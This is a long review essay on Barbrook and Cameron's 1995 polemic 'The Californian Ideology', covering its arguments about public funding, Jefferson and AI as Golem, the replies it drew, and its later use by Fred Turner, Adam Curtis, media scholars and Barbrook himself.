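# The Influence of "The Californian Ideology" on Critiques of Silicon Valley and AI Boosterism

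## What the 1995 essay argued and how its first readers replied

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two lecturers at the University of Westminster in London, published "The Californian Ideology" in 1995. The essay is a polemic against the politics of the West Coast computer industry and of *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine that had covered the industry enthusiastically since 1993. Barbrook and Cameron used the name Californian Ideology for the belief that new technology and free markets will together deliver the freedom the 1960s counterculture wanted. People who have never read the essay now use the name for Silicon Valley's politics in general, and critics of the AI industry have used it to criticize AI boosterism, the public promotion of AI as inevitable and broadly beneficial, usually by people with a stake in its growth.

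The timing partly explains why the argument was so heated. The web had just reached the general public, and the Republicans had just won Congress. Schneider (2025) recalls in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* that Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, was on the cover of *Wired* in August 1995. Barbrook and Cameron, who had recently founded a research centre for "hypermedia" (their word for the merger of media, computing and telecommunications), wanted a manifesto that would set them apart from all this.

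The essay exists in several versions. *Mute*, a London art and politics magazine, printed the short *Californian Ideology* (1995) on 1 September of that year. Barbrook and Cameron also posted a longer *Californian Ideology* to nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture. According to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook*, a volume of conference proceedings reprinted the essay in January 1996, and the journal *Science as Culture* published a revision later that year. Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015) has the fullest notes and adds a preface by Barbrook. Some of the changes are small, such as "hi-tech artisans" in 1995 becoming "digital artisans". Others affect the argument, and the most quoted pages on AI are rather different in the magazine and the longer text.

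### How hippies and free-marketeers came to agree

On 15 May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died of gunshot wounds and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron set out to explain why, less than thirty years later, the heirs of both sides held much the same view of computers.

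Barbrook and Cameron begin their explanation with the New Left, the 1960s movement that sought change through protest and political organisation. They treat the Bay Area's New Left and hippies as more or less the same people, who campaigned against war and racism and rebelled through dress, sex and drugs. Fred Turner later showed that these were two separate movements. In Barbrook and Cameron's account, some of these people rejected faith in science and wanted to return to nature. Others had read the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and expected electronic media to bring down big business and big government more or less unaided, so they went into community radio, video collectives and amateur computer clubs. The movement's political programme failed after state repression broke part of the movement and commerce absorbed much of the rest, though the cultural freedoms survived.

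The "virtual class" enjoyed those freedoms in the 1990s. Barbrook and Cameron took the phrase from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein, and it covers well-paid engineers, designers and media workers, along with some entrepreneurs. Companies could not put these people on an assembly line or replace them with machines, so managers hired them on fixed-term contracts. The skilled workers among them, the digital artisans, controlled their own pace and often their place of work, but had no guarantee of a job after the contract ended. An outlook that endorses both the market and personal freedom suits such workers well, because they cannot easily oppose a market in which their generous pay might stop, and they resent any authority that interferes.

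This outlook contained two conflicting futures. One was the electronic agora, a public forum on the network where everyone could speak freely. Howard Rheingold, who wrote *The Virtual Community*, expected volunteers who gave information away to displace both corporations and government. The other was the electronic marketplace, a free market beyond the state's reach, which Gingrich and his advisers Alvin and Heidi Toffler favoured. Competition there would dissolve monopolies, and any programmer could become an entrepreneur. Barbrook and Cameron accuse the Californians of "believing in both visions at the same time" and criticising neither.

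Technological determinism, the belief that technology and not human choice decides how society develops, made this merger of the New Left and the New Right possible. If technology will bring freedom anyway, nobody has to choose which kind. Hostility to the state also united the two camps, because the New Left resented the government for funding weapons and the New Right resented it for meddling in markets. Barbrook and Cameron add that Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, equated the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution, which makes regulation an offence against nature. In the *Mute* text, they say more bluntly than they do later that such a creed implies that debates about the future "have now become meaningless".

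"The Californian Ideology" is a work of ideology critique, the method of showing that ideas presented as neutral or inevitable serve a particular group's interests. Barbrook and Cameron reason that the interest here is partly in avoiding tax, because people in the industry would find it harder to refuse taxes for health care, housing and schools if they admitted how much public money had gone into it. That is plausible, but they give little evidence of what the virtual class thought. They cite Dennis Hayes's 1989 book about Silicon Valley and, in the later text, Douglas Coupland's novel *Microserfs* for the class's working life. They rely mostly on *Wired* and books by the magazine's favourite authors for its beliefs.

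### Who paid for the computer

The essay is stronger on the history of computing, which it uses to argue against neoliberalism, the policy outlook that favours markets, privatisation and deregulation over public provision. Its first example is a British government grant of £17,470 for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, "a small fortune in 1834". (The *Mute* text has £517,470.) This is an odd choice, because a libertarian could have used the same grant to warn against public funding. Babbage never finished the engine, which was a calculating machine and not a programmable computer, and the government eventually gave up on it.

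The essay's twentieth-century examples of state funding are stronger than its earlier ones. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and the military budget subsidised the generations that followed. The German High Command, by contrast, refused the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse further money in 1941. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on federal money, which came through the military and the universities. California itself owed its irrigation, highways and universities to public spending, and its electronics firms had relied for decades on orders for planes and missiles. Americans have always had state planning, Barbrook and Cameron write, "only they call it the defence budget". When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip business, California's libertarian capitalists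 joined a state-sponsored cartel.

Free-market accounts leave out unpaid work as often as they leave out the state's role. Hobbyists who wanted cheap machines invented the personal computer, and their habit of sharing helped make Apple and Microsoft possible. Students who wanted to play fantasy games over a network wrote the program that made live group conversation possible. Barbrook and Cameron say that a mixed economy of the state, private firms and volunteers built the internet and Silicon Valley. For them, the only open question was what sort of mixed economy would come next. This part of the essay has held up well, but it refutes only the claim that entrepreneurs built the industry alone. Someone could accept all this history and still believe that the state, having funded the start, should leave the rest to business.

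Barbrook and Cameron make a second historical argument, about Thomas Jefferson. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had called in *Wired* in 1993 for a "Jeffersonian democracy" in cyberspace. Jefferson wanted every American to have at least 50 acres, so that no citizen would depend on another, but he also owned nearly 200 people. In his republic, some people's freedom depended on the forced labour of others. Barbrook and Cameron see a milder version of this in California, where non-union workers made chips in unhealthy factories and telephone companies passed over poor districts as unprofitable. Jefferson's slaveholding does not refute Kapor's case for a decentralised network, but it does raise the question of who would be left out, which *Wired*'s writers seldom asked.

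Barbrook and Cameron cited Minitel as an example of another way to develop online services. The nationalised French telephone company launched it in 1981 and gave a free terminal to anyone willing to do without a paper directory, which brought in enough users for commercial and community services to thrive. Millions of people booked tickets, flirted and organised politically on Minitel years before the web. Barbrook and Cameron wanted Europe to repeat the method by bringing fibre-optic cable to every home at the lowest possible price, which would also create jobs at a time of mass unemployment. They proposed a mixed network rather than a purely state one, in which companies would sell films and music and amateurs and artists would make things nobody had foreseen.

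### Cyborg masters and robot slaves

In the longer text, a section with this title extends the argument about Jefferson to artificial intelligence. Barbrook and Cameron first claim that fear of a rebellious underclass had spoiled the Californians' faith that technology would liberate everyone. They then describe the dumb waiter, a small lift that brought food from the kitchen to Jefferson's dining room at Monticello. It spared him the sight of the people who did the work, and Barbrook and Cameron believed that rich Californians wanted something similar on a larger scale.

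The Extropians, a Californian movement active from the late 1980s, hoped to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. Barbrook and Cameron describe them as dreaming of escape from "wetware", slang for the biological brain and body, to become living machines. The hippies had treated self-development as part of freeing society. On this reading, the Extropians still pursued self-development but gave up on freeing society, and immortality would go to those who could afford it, as it does to the rich families in William Gibson's science fiction. This discussion is not in the *Mute* text, which mentions the Extropians only once, in passing.

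The other form was a mechanical servant, which both texts describe in nearly the same words. White Californians depended on darker-skinned people for factory work, harvesting, childcare and gardening. Barbrook and Cameron write that after the Los Angeles riots of 1992, white Californians feared these people would one day demand their liberation. Machines would be safer servants, so the search for AI "reveals this desire for the Golem", the clay figure of Jewish legend that obeys its maker. In their version, the Golem has skin the colour of earth and insides of sand, the raw material of silicon chips. The *Mute* text also refers to Hegel, for whom the master's tragedy is that he cannot do without the slave.

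The essay's economic argument is that technology can "store or amplify labour", but people must always invent, build and maintain the machines. Barbrook and Cameron conclude: "Slave labour cannot be obtained without somebody being enslaved."

The passage is memorable but much weaker than the pages on public funding. It bases its explanation of why people pursued AI on Asimov's robot stories and a reading of Californian racial politics, with no testimony from anyone who worked in the field. Gary Kamiya, who accepted the essay's main points in the online magazine *Salon* in January 1997, called the link between high-tech libertarianism and racism "ludicrous". The labour argument also has a gap. Even if machines always need people to maintain them, those people could be free and well paid rather than enslaved. Barbrook and Cameron also offer no argument for their assertion that every future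 machine will need such people. A narrower claim is still defensible and can be checked case by case: a machine that seems to work by itself may depend on poorly paid people somewhere in its production, like those in the chip factories.

### The first replies

In *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) count seven responses to the essay, the first of them in the next issue of *Mute*.

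Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected to the essay's history. He wrote that technological utopianism was "hardly a defining characteristic of the counter-culture", and for the 1960s he was largely right. In *The Countercultural Critique*, Fred Turner recalls that the student marchers of Berkeley's Free Speech Movement saw computers as "technologies of dehumanization", tied to bureaucracy and the Vietnam War. But Barbrook and Cameron had allowed for hippies who rejected science, and their case needs only an influential minority who did not, which existed. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, writes of people in the counterculture who insisted on having both the best of high tech and the best of Haight-Ashbury, San Francisco's hippie district. He also finds founders of California's computer industry among the rebels and drop-outs. Kaplan's objection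 therefore limits the thesis but does not refute it, since the ideology descends from one strand of the counterculture, which a reader of the essay could easily take for the whole.

Celia Pearce, a game designer who counted herself a member of the virtual class, agreed with the essay's diagnosis but objected mainly to its picture of self-absorbed yuppies behind suburban gates. She wrote that people at the front of the digital revolution took "tremendous personal risk" and that small firms survived by teaching and helping one another. Barbrook and Cameron had already said that contract workers lacked security, so on that point she added to their argument more than she contradicted it. The term "virtual class" covers both the founder of a struggling studio and a well-paid engineer at a large company, who face different dangers and may well want different things from government. This makes it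 hard to say whose interest the ideology serves.

David Hudson, who edited the online journal *Rewired*, broadly accepted the thesis in June 1996 but denied that *Wired* represented the whole industry. Opinion in the industry surely did vary, but the best evidence that Barbrook and Cameron had read *Wired* itself correctly comes from Hudson's interview with its founding editor, Louis Rossetto. In Hudson's *What Kind of Libertarian?* (1996), Rossetto reaffirms Kapor's Jeffersonian democracy, declares that "State power today is impotent" and insists that there is "no alternative to a world that's out of control". His claim that holding *Wired* responsible for the views it printed was like "blaming the weatherperson for the weather" is plainly determinist. Yet Rossetto also named telephone and media companies that clung to monopoly among the enemies of freedom, and he recalled an older libertarianism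 of the left with some warmth, so the magazine's politics were less simply pro-business than the essay suggests. Kelly later wrote on his blog, The Technium, that he had first thought the ideology imaginary but had grown "more sympathetic to its reality".

The Italian writer Franco Berardi rejected the essay's remedy, arguing that a European way through state intervention made little sense when Europe was falling behind in technology. Rossetto agreed in harsher terms and blamed high taxes and state-funded projects. The record of the 1990s supports much of their argument. A late-1990s column in MIT Technology Review describes Europe's computer companies as "virtually wiped out", though its author thought a European revival was under way. The column also notes that the World Wide Web came from a physics laboratory in Switzerland. Governments funded that laboratory, but American start-ups made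 the money. European public funding could therefore produce a major invention, and Europe's weakness was in making money from it.

Minitel's history fits that pattern. Barbrook and Cameron already called its technology dated in the 1990s, and France Télécom switched it off in June 2012, long after the web had taken over its uses. In his 2015 preface, Barbrook concedes that he had expected the system to spread to England and that the internet drew on the much greater power of the personal computer. He still maintains that Minitel proves a computer network need not be neoliberal. It does prove that a state monopoly could put a whole population online early, which *Wired*'s writers would have thought impossible, but not that such a monopoly can keep up with newer technology. Minitel was also commercial. As Barbrook points out, it charged for its services through premium phone lines, while the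 American internet filled up with things people gave away.

Rossetto objected mainly to the essay's argument about access. He called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" and said Barbrook and Cameron did not understand how technology spreads. He argued that rich early adopters pay high prices, which finance improvement and mass production until the product is cheap enough for everyone. On this view, a gap between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor" is a stage on the way to general access, and a state that tries to close it too early will only delay that access.

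He had a strong case about devices. Barbrook's preface supports it, crediting falling prices for computers and modems with bringing ordinary English users online after the privatised British Telecom had declined to build anything like Minitel. By 2015 Barbrook was comparing the network to water or power and describing students who had never lived without it. The essay predicted lasting exclusion for poor American districts, which did not happen in that form. Barbrook and Cameron seem to have become less certain of this prediction quite early. In the nettime text, the inhabitants of poor inner cities "are prevented from accessing" online services for lack of money, but in the revised text they are "threatened with exclusion".

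Even when devices are cheap, a telephone company has little reason to lay cable or provide good service in a district where it expects no profit. Most poor Americans did get online, many of them through a phone and without a fixed connection at home, and income is still a strong predictor of who has broadband. About two billion people, most of them in poorer countries, have no internet connection.

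## How Fred Turner, Adam Curtis and media scholars used the idea

The people who replied to the essay in the 1990s had just read it, but it is often unclear whether later writers had read it at all. A citation is the best evidence, because it proves that a writer knew the essay and usually shows what they took from it. Use of the name "Californian Ideology" without a citation is weaker evidence, because Barbrook and Cameron coined the phrase but later writers may have picked it up from someone else. A similar argument with neither the name nor a citation is almost no evidence by itself.

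Resemblance to "The Californian Ideology" is weak evidence of its influence because similar arguments are older than the essay, and a later critic could have got them elsewhere. Hepp and colleagues point to two scholars of computing, Kling and Iacono, who wrote about "computerization movements" in 1988. Kling and Iacono studied the campaigns for AI, office automation, personal computing and two other technologies, and found much the same beliefs in each: computers are central to a better world, better computers will improve it further, and more computing is always good.

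### Turner and the Whole Earth network

Fred Turner, a journalist who became a professor of communication at Stanford, cited the essay years before he published his own history of the subject. In *Cyberspace as the New Frontier?*, Turner (1999) asked why so many people described the internet as a frontier. He agreed with Barbrook and Cameron that a computing elite had promoted the image partly to benefit its own class, but he thought it also soothed that elite's anxieties. One of his examples was Ellen Ullman, a 46-year-old freelance software engineer who was tiring after teaching herself six higher-level programming languages and dozens of other tools since 1971. Clients hired her for one job and then dropped her. Turner argued that the frontier myth let people in her position "celebrate what they cannot avoid".

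Barbrook and Cameron said that digital artisans lacked security. Turner explained how that insecurity could make the ideology attractive. He also used two of their sources on working life, Hayes's book and Coupland's novel. This may mean he had studied the essay closely, though anyone writing about Silicon Valley in the 1990s might have picked the same two.

By the mid-2000s, Turner was more critical. In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, he still found value in "The Californian Ideology" but complained that critics of this kind treat class as the source of ideology and look no further. He argued that they can describe what *Wired*'s writers believed, but not how computers and hippie ideals came together. The complaint is fair, since Barbrook and Cameron say little about the years between the 1960s and the 1990s.

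Turner illustrates what he sees as a better explanation with a weekend in 1984. The journalist Steven Levy had just published *Hackers*, which claimed that three generations of programmers shared an unwritten ethic, including free information and mistrust of authority. After reading it, Stewart Brand, a veteran of the San Francisco counterculture, and Kevin Kelly, the future *Wired* editor, brought about 150 hackers together at Fort Cronkhite, near San Francisco. The guests could not agree on whether the ethic obliged them to give away their code. Richard Greenblatt of MIT said it did, while Robert Woodhead was willing to give away the tools he used to make games but not the games themselves. However, they agreed that being a hacker was something to be proud of.

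Until then the press had mostly portrayed hackers as antisocial and possibly criminal. Reporters now quoted Ted Nelson, one of the guests, calling the event "the Woodstock of the computer elite". One article described Brand as a long-time supporter of hackers, although according to Turner he had had only "fleeting contacts" with the industry until shortly before. Some hackers had been hippies, but Brand, his guests and the reporters helped create the public image of the hacker as a cultural rebel that weekend.

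*From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) tells the story of Brand's network over three decades. Much of the evidence also appears in an article, *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005), for which Turner interviewed Brand, Howard Rheingold and a dozen others and worked in their organisations' archives. In spring 1968 Brand, who had just inherited $100,000 in stock, noticed that his friends were leaving San Francisco for communes and thought they would need supplies. The first *Whole Earth Catalog* had 61 pages and listed 133 items, among them books by the designer Buckminster Fuller, a one-man sawmill and a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator costing $4,900. Brand and his readers reviewed the items and told people where to buy them, but Brand did not sell them himself. Readers who had never met came to see themselves as one group. Over the next four years the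 *Catalog* sold more than 1.5 million copies.

In 1985 the *Catalog* became the model for the WELL, a text-only discussion system that people reached by telephone line. Many of the Bay Area's engineers and writers were freelance by then, and they used the WELL both for company and to hear about work. Because these freelancers found jobs by talking to friends, the WELL helps explain how anyone could believe in the electronic agora and the electronic marketplace at once, a question Barbrook and Cameron left open.

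Brand, Kelly, Rheingold and others from the network helped create *Wired* in 1993. In *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene* (2015), a published conversation with Jandrić, Turner recalls seeing his first copy of *Wired* in San Diego and wondering why a hero of the 1960s was promoting computers. He traced the magazine's writers back in time and found that many of them had met through the *Catalog*.

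The *Catalog*'s first readers were what Turner calls the New Communalists, rather than the New Left. They were the part of the counterculture that turned from politics to communes, tools and changed consciousness. Historians estimate that Americans founded between 2,000 and 6,000 communes in the seven years after 1965, compared with more than 600 in the previous two centuries. The *Catalog* came out at the height of the Vietnam War and almost completely ignored it. McCarthy (2008) recounts in *Fred Turner, From Counterculture to Cyberculture* that when a reader complained about this, Brand answered that action based on guilt only makes a situation worse.

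Barbrook and Cameron needed technological determinism and a shared dislike of the state to explain how heirs of the New Left ended up agreeing with Newt Gingrich. Turner's evidence leaves much less to explain, because the New Communalists had already given up on parties and institutions and put their hopes in small groups with good tools. People with those hopes can welcome deregulation without abandoning much of what they believe.

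Turner's book also criticises writers who trace the internet's communal spirit to "a single, authentically revolutionary social movement" that capitalism crushed or absorbed, which is a good description of what Barbrook and Cameron wrote. If Brand's readers were never revolutionaries, Silicon Valley did not betray their revolution. Turner's political conclusion is still close to Barbrook and Cameron's. In *Don't Be Evil* (2017), he says that the New Left "did politics to change politics", and he told Jandrić that it would respond to online monitoring by working through democratic institutions to regulate the companies responsible.

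Turner strengthens the essay on two other points. First, while Barbrook and Cameron treated the Cold War state as the industry's funder, Turner shows that its laboratories also supplied some of the ideas, because military researchers worked in loose, entrepreneurial teams and learned to describe people, machines and societies as information systems. Hippies then read about these ideas in Norbert Wiener and Fuller. Even the geodesic dome, the communes' favourite housing, was first marketed by Fuller to the American military to cover radar bases. Second, the book's conclusion, which McCarthy quotes, keeps the defensible part of the essay's "robot slaves" argument and leaves out the Golem. It describes the labourers who build computers and take them apart, often among toxic chemicals, and whom the prophets of the 1990s did not see.

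Turner's method of working backwards from *Wired*'s contributors shows what they had in common, but not what an ordinary chip engineer believed. Some people also belonged to both countercultures, so the New Left deserves some credit for the personal computer, even if it deserves little for *Wired*. Lee Felsenstein, who came to Fort Cronkhite, had taken part in Berkeley's Free Speech Movement and saw personal computers as a way to take power from institutions.

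The citations show that Turner knew the essay early and developed his own approach partly in opposition to it, but not that it gave him his question, which he credits to that copy of *Wired*.

### Curtis adds Ayn Rand

On 23 May 2011, BBC Two broadcast the first part of *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a series by the British documentary maker Adam Curtis. The episode, "Love and Power", begins with Ayn Rand, the Russian-born novelist who taught that people should live for their own happiness. Her reading group in New York, the Collective, included the young economist Alan Greenspan.

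Rand's ideas then spread to California. According to *A Documentary by Adam Curtis* (2011), a blog synopsis, people in Silicon Valley came to believe that computer networks could stabilise a society without political control and that individuals could become "Randian heroes". Pulse Media's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2011) describes the economic side of the dream as a global capitalism without risk or boom and bust. Greenspan, who was chairman of the Federal Reserve by the 1990s, became convinced that computers had made the economy more productive than the statistics showed, and he let the boom continue. Curtis traces the consequences through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and China's purchases of American debt, which kept credit cheap, to the crash of 2008. He concludes that computers were supposed to make everyone a hero, but people instead feel like "helpless components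 in a global system".

Curtis calls these beliefs the Californian Ideology, but neither his concluding narration nor the synopsis mentions Barbrook or Cameron. The essay very probably influenced him, but he could have picked up the phrase second-hand, since it had been circulating for sixteen years.

Curtis did not get Ayn Rand from "The Californian Ideology". The 2015 text of the essay never mentions her, and it traces the ideology to people like Jefferson, McLuhan, the Tofflers and Asimov. People who remember the Californian Ideology as a theory about Rand are probably thinking of Curtis's television series.

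Reviewers enjoyed the episode and noticed its leap from Ayn Rand to Silicon Valley. According to The Arts Desk's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace, BBC Two*, Curtis gets from Rand to Silicon Valley to Wall Street "in one giant bound". The Conversation's broadly admiring review, *All Watched Over tells us information isn't power, technology isn't freedom*, calls the link between Rand and the 1960s counterculture "an unexpected move". Day (2011), in *TV review*, found the whole series "riveting".

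Rand has a solid link to Greenspan but not to the counterculture. She detested hippies, and Turner's communards hoped to merge in a shared consciousness, which is close to the opposite of what she taught. She fits the free-market side of *Wired* better. McCarthy notes that the magazine's founder was a libertarian and a former college Republican, and the Whole Earth story does not explain people like him very well. But two groups can admire the same novelist without either influencing the other. Greenspan had been in Rand's circle since the 1950s and did not need Silicon Valley's influence to distrust regulation.

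### What media scholars found

Media scholars began citing the essay early. Streeter (1999), in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, says his work "confirms and elaborates" Barbrook and Cameron's argument that computer culture joined a 1960s attitude to libertarian politics. He also describes how this mixture felt to the people who held it. He compares the feeling to Romantic poetry and thinks it helps explain why neoliberalism succeeded.

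Alice Marwick's 2013 book is an ethnographic study of Web 2.0, the wave of social media companies that followed the dot-com crash. She found people who took intelligence and drive as indicators of success, had an almost mythological trust in entrepreneurs and idealised the internet as a utopian space. The passages that Hepp and colleagues quote from her closely resemble the essay. This is more useful for testing the essay than another citation would be, because Barbrook and Cameron had inferred the beliefs of a class mostly from a magazine, while Marwick found similar beliefs among people who worked in the industry a decade later. In 2017 she added that the ideology was no longer tied to a place. People around the world imagine Silicon Valley as the home of innovation and expect internet technology to solve their own local problems.

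Hepp and colleagues introduced a special section of the *International Journal of Communication* in June 2023 that traced the idea in newer settings. Ann Brody, Tamara Kneese and Julie Frizzo-Barker studied Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company runs), through speeches that Brand and the entrepreneur Jeff Berns gave at a developers' conference in Prague. Strikingly, Brand was speaking about half a century after the first *Catalog*. Both men used frontier imagery, and the technology they presented as open and decentralised also tended to become another business. However, two speeches by invited guests are weak evidence of what Ethereum's developers think.

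Nathan Schneider traces the frontier practice of "homesteading", in which settlers claimed land in the American West, into everyday online life. Rheingold had put the word in the subtitle of *The Virtual Community*. Schneider argues that the habit is built into Californian software, and that products which promised to deepen democracy have weakened it. He thinks people who want something better will need to learn political skills as well as write different code. James Miller read books about driverless cars and found that their writers, mostly engineers and software developers, formed an informal community that promised the cars would solve social problems. Governments had often funded their work before they settled in Silicon Valley to profit from it, much as Barbrook and Cameron would have expected.

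Other contributors found people who resisted. Hepp and Schmitz did fieldwork in makerspaces, local workshops with shared tools, and heard members criticise the Californian leaders of the Maker movement while keeping some of its faith in technology. Fredy Mora-Gámez and Sarah Davies found that communities of crafters and repairers spent much of their effort on care and emotional work. In South Korea, Danbi Yoo studied civic hackers, programmers who work on public problems. The dominant story there, which the government promoted, was that volunteers and start-ups would use public data to revive the economy. The hackers rejected that aim and set up their own groups, which put open and equal participation first.

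Annenberg Press (2023), in *International Journal of Communication Publishes a Special Section*, announced that the articles reveal an ideology that "remains alive and well". The Korean and repair studies don't support so strong a claim. Part of the problem is that the concept has become loose. Hepp and colleagues write that even critical makers keep returning to a core idea of the ideology, that digital technology can bring about a better society. By that test, Barbrook and Cameron would count as believers too, since they wanted fibre-optic cable in every home. But their definition also required faith in free markets, and without that requirement it covers nearly everyone who has been hopeful about computers.

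The editors judge the 1995 essay more carefully. They call it "overstated at various points" and "a polemic as much as an analysis", but they cite Turner and Marwick as reasons not to dismiss it as a caricature. They also distinguish movements that fight a political opponent from what they call pioneer communities, which work closely with business. Their main example of the latter is the Whole Earth network, and they think such groups did more than the protest movements to spread the ideology.

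They also return to the argument over whether states can offer an alternative. European privacy law has changed how Californian platforms behave but has not produced serious competitors. China has been the most successful at keeping the ideology out. It blocked American platforms, which protected its own companies while they grew, and disciplined those companies when they became too powerful. China is a better counterexample than Minitel to Rossetto's claim that government involvement only holds technology back, although Barbrook and Cameron did not have an authoritarian state in mind.

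### Anniversary verdicts

In 2015, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling posted on his *Wired* blog that the essay had been "vindicated by the corporate take-over of the Net" and by the exposure of American mass surveillance. People often quote this as an admission by *Wired* itself. The same sentence appears in the publisher's blurb for Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution*, which came out that year, and Sterling almost certainly copied it from there.

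Sterling's opinion seems to have changed over the years. In *The computer revolution is running out of steam*, an interview with Telepolis, he called the talk about *Wired* and the Californian ideology "really peculiar", because he knew the magazine's founders. In *Well, so long, "California Ideology"*, a message to the nettime list, Sterling (2022) called the essay "prescient" and mentioned that he had archived it. He was passing on, with some amusement, an editorial by Gideon Lichfield, who was then running *Wired*. Lichfield wrote that the magazine had once been the bible of techno-utopianism and had been wrong "to think tech itself was the solution", since people create change. He had abandoned the determinism that Barbrook and Cameron accused *Wired* of in 1995, but he did not mention their essay and could easily have reached his conclusion from the events of the past thirty years.

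Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, cite the essay throughout and try to update its two futures. In their account, the electronic agora turned into largely unregulated social media platforms in the late 2000s, and the electronic marketplace turned into a surveillance economy and platform capitalism, in which companies profit by owning the place where others trade. This is a useful addition because Barbrook and Cameron expected the two visions to conflict, but they coexist comfortably on a platform like Facebook, where people talk for free and the company sells advertisers access to them. However, it also shifts the meaning of "Californian Ideology" from a belief to an outcome. Rheingold hoped for a public forum and Gingrich for open competition, but neither hoped for a few large companies that own the forum and record what people do there.

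## What Barbrook later said about the essay

Barbrook has returned to "The Californian Ideology" several times since 1995, mostly without Cameron, who left to work at Benetton's design college in Italy and died in 2012. He still thinks the essay was right, but some of his later statements about how ideas work are hard to reconcile with it.

### Silicon Valley as the Soviet Union

In 1998 Lance Strate of Fordham University asked Barbrook to liven up a conference on Marshall McLuhan, who had once taught there. McLuhan liked to provoke audiences with wild assertions he called probes, and Strate wanted something similar. Almost everyone then saw the internet as the triumph of the free market, so Barbrook argued the opposite. He opened by saying that the US military had funded "the only working model of communism in human history". The talk became "Cyber-Communism" (1999), which also appears in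 Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution*.

The first half compares Silicon Valley's faith in progress with Stalinism. Barbrook traces both to Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French thinker who expected industrial growth to free everyone from poverty and ignorance. The Soviet leaders still promised this but put a small party in charge until it came true, and Stalin came to measure progress by the output of steel and tractors. According to Barbrook, Silicon Valley's gurus wanted the "digerati", an elite of entrepreneurs and experts, to lead the masses in the same way, and they measured progress by how many people owned computers and mobile phones. He sets out the parallels in two columns, with *Pravda* opposite *Wired* and purges opposite downsizing.

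Some of this is plainly a joke, but people can use a promise of freedom with no date to excuse almost anything in the meantime. Barbrook quotes Rossetto's claim that society has no have-nots, only "have-laters". This is a weak example, because Rossetto did explain that falling prices would let the poor catch up, and he was largely right about devices. The comparison works better against people who promise a utopia and never explain how it will reach everyone.

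In the second half, Barbrook argues that people online had already begun to escape the market. The scientists who built the internet were used to giving their papers away, because their careers depended on being cited. They designed a network that copies material every time someone connects. Each extra copy costs almost nothing, so users receive far more than they could ever contribute. Ted Nelson had designed a rival system, Xanadu, that would track and charge for the use of other people's work, and Barbrook thinks it failed because payment discouraged collaboration. Volunteers were writing Linux, a free operating system, and in 1999 "MP3" overtook "sex" as the most popular search term. Even Eric Raymond, a libertarian programmer, campaigned for software that people could share freely. Barbrook concludes that Americans were "engaged in the slow process of superseding capitalism".

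Barbrook knew that companies such as AOL and Yahoo were already making money from what people gave away, and he expected gifts and commodities to remain mixed for some time. But he thought the gift economy would gradually win, and so far the companies have done better. IBM and Microsoft, for example, now help pay for Linux. The prediction is also awkward because "The Californian Ideology" had mocked Rheingold in 1995 for assuming that a gift economy would inevitably displace corporations. Four years later Barbrook was predicting much the same thing, though he relied on Marx's theory of economic development where Rheingold had relied on community activists.

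In 2015 Barbrook called the essay a satire of the dot-com bubble, "both prescient and dated". Satire is a good enough defence of the Stalin comparison, but it doesn't cover the gift economy, which he was still citing in earnest.

Barbrook later wrote on the website openDemocracy that the dot-com crash of 2000 had shattered "the dreams of the Californian ideology", but only temporarily, since investors were paying premium prices for internet shares again by the mid-2000s.

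### Thinking machines at the World's Fair

Barbrook's *Imaginary Futures* (2007) goes back to the Cold War. At the age of seven he had visited the 1964 New York World's Fair with his parents, on the way to a year in Boston, where his father, who taught American politics, was visiting MIT. Barbrook says the CIA paid for that year. According to Workers' Liberty (2017), the book opens with his return to the site in 2005, when he realised that the high-tech utopia promised in his childhood was still supposedly imminent. In a related conference paper, *New York Prophecies*, Barbrook examines IBM's pavilion, which promoted artificial intelligence while other exhibitors promised unmetered nuclear electricity and holidays on the moon. He argues that such predictions protect present economic arrangements by making them look like the product of another time.

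In January 2023, Barbrook explained the Cold War part of the argument to the podcast host Matthew Sheffield in *Richard Barbrook on libertarianism, neoliberalism and "Californian Ideology"*. Soviet reformers of the late 1950s hoped that computer networks would rescue central planning, which reacted too slowly to what people wanted. Barbrook illustrated the problem with an example from a later decade, when factories produced white flared jeans for ABBA fans, but by then punk had arrived and everyone wanted black skinny ones. Some Americans feared a "cybernetic gap" alongside the supposed missile gap. They put money into networks and, because they could not promise communism, promised an "information society" instead.

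This account explains why AI attracted support better than the 1995 passage about the Golem does, because it identifies people who had a budget and a reason to spend it. It explains less well why researchers wanted to build thinking machines.

### The preface of 2015

For the essay's twentieth anniversary, Barbrook wrote a preface called "The Owl of Minerva Flies at Dusk". He recalls a spring evening in 1995 when Cameron thrust a copy of *Wired* at him and complained about English people who would never support privatising the National Health Service but accepted "every neoliberal idiocy" about the internet. The two wrote the essay over a few weeks, with plenty of beer and cannabis, and took turns revising it. It began as a response to attitudes they had noticed in London, and they first hoped to influence English internet pioneers.

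Barbrook lists four inconsistencies in *Wired*'s politics that he says people still promote "in new disguises": the magazine's claim to the hippies' legacy, its habit of crediting entrepreneurs alone for the internet, its technological determinism and its praise of Jeffersonian democracy. His main evidence that these ideas had survived is that many people still expected American technology to free them, especially after protesters used Facebook and Twitter in the Arab Spring and Occupy movements of 2011. This is reasonable evidence that technological determinism had survived, but it is irrelevant to the praise of Jeffersonian democracy. By 2023 Barbrook himself was saying that Jefferson's slaveholding was no longer controversial.

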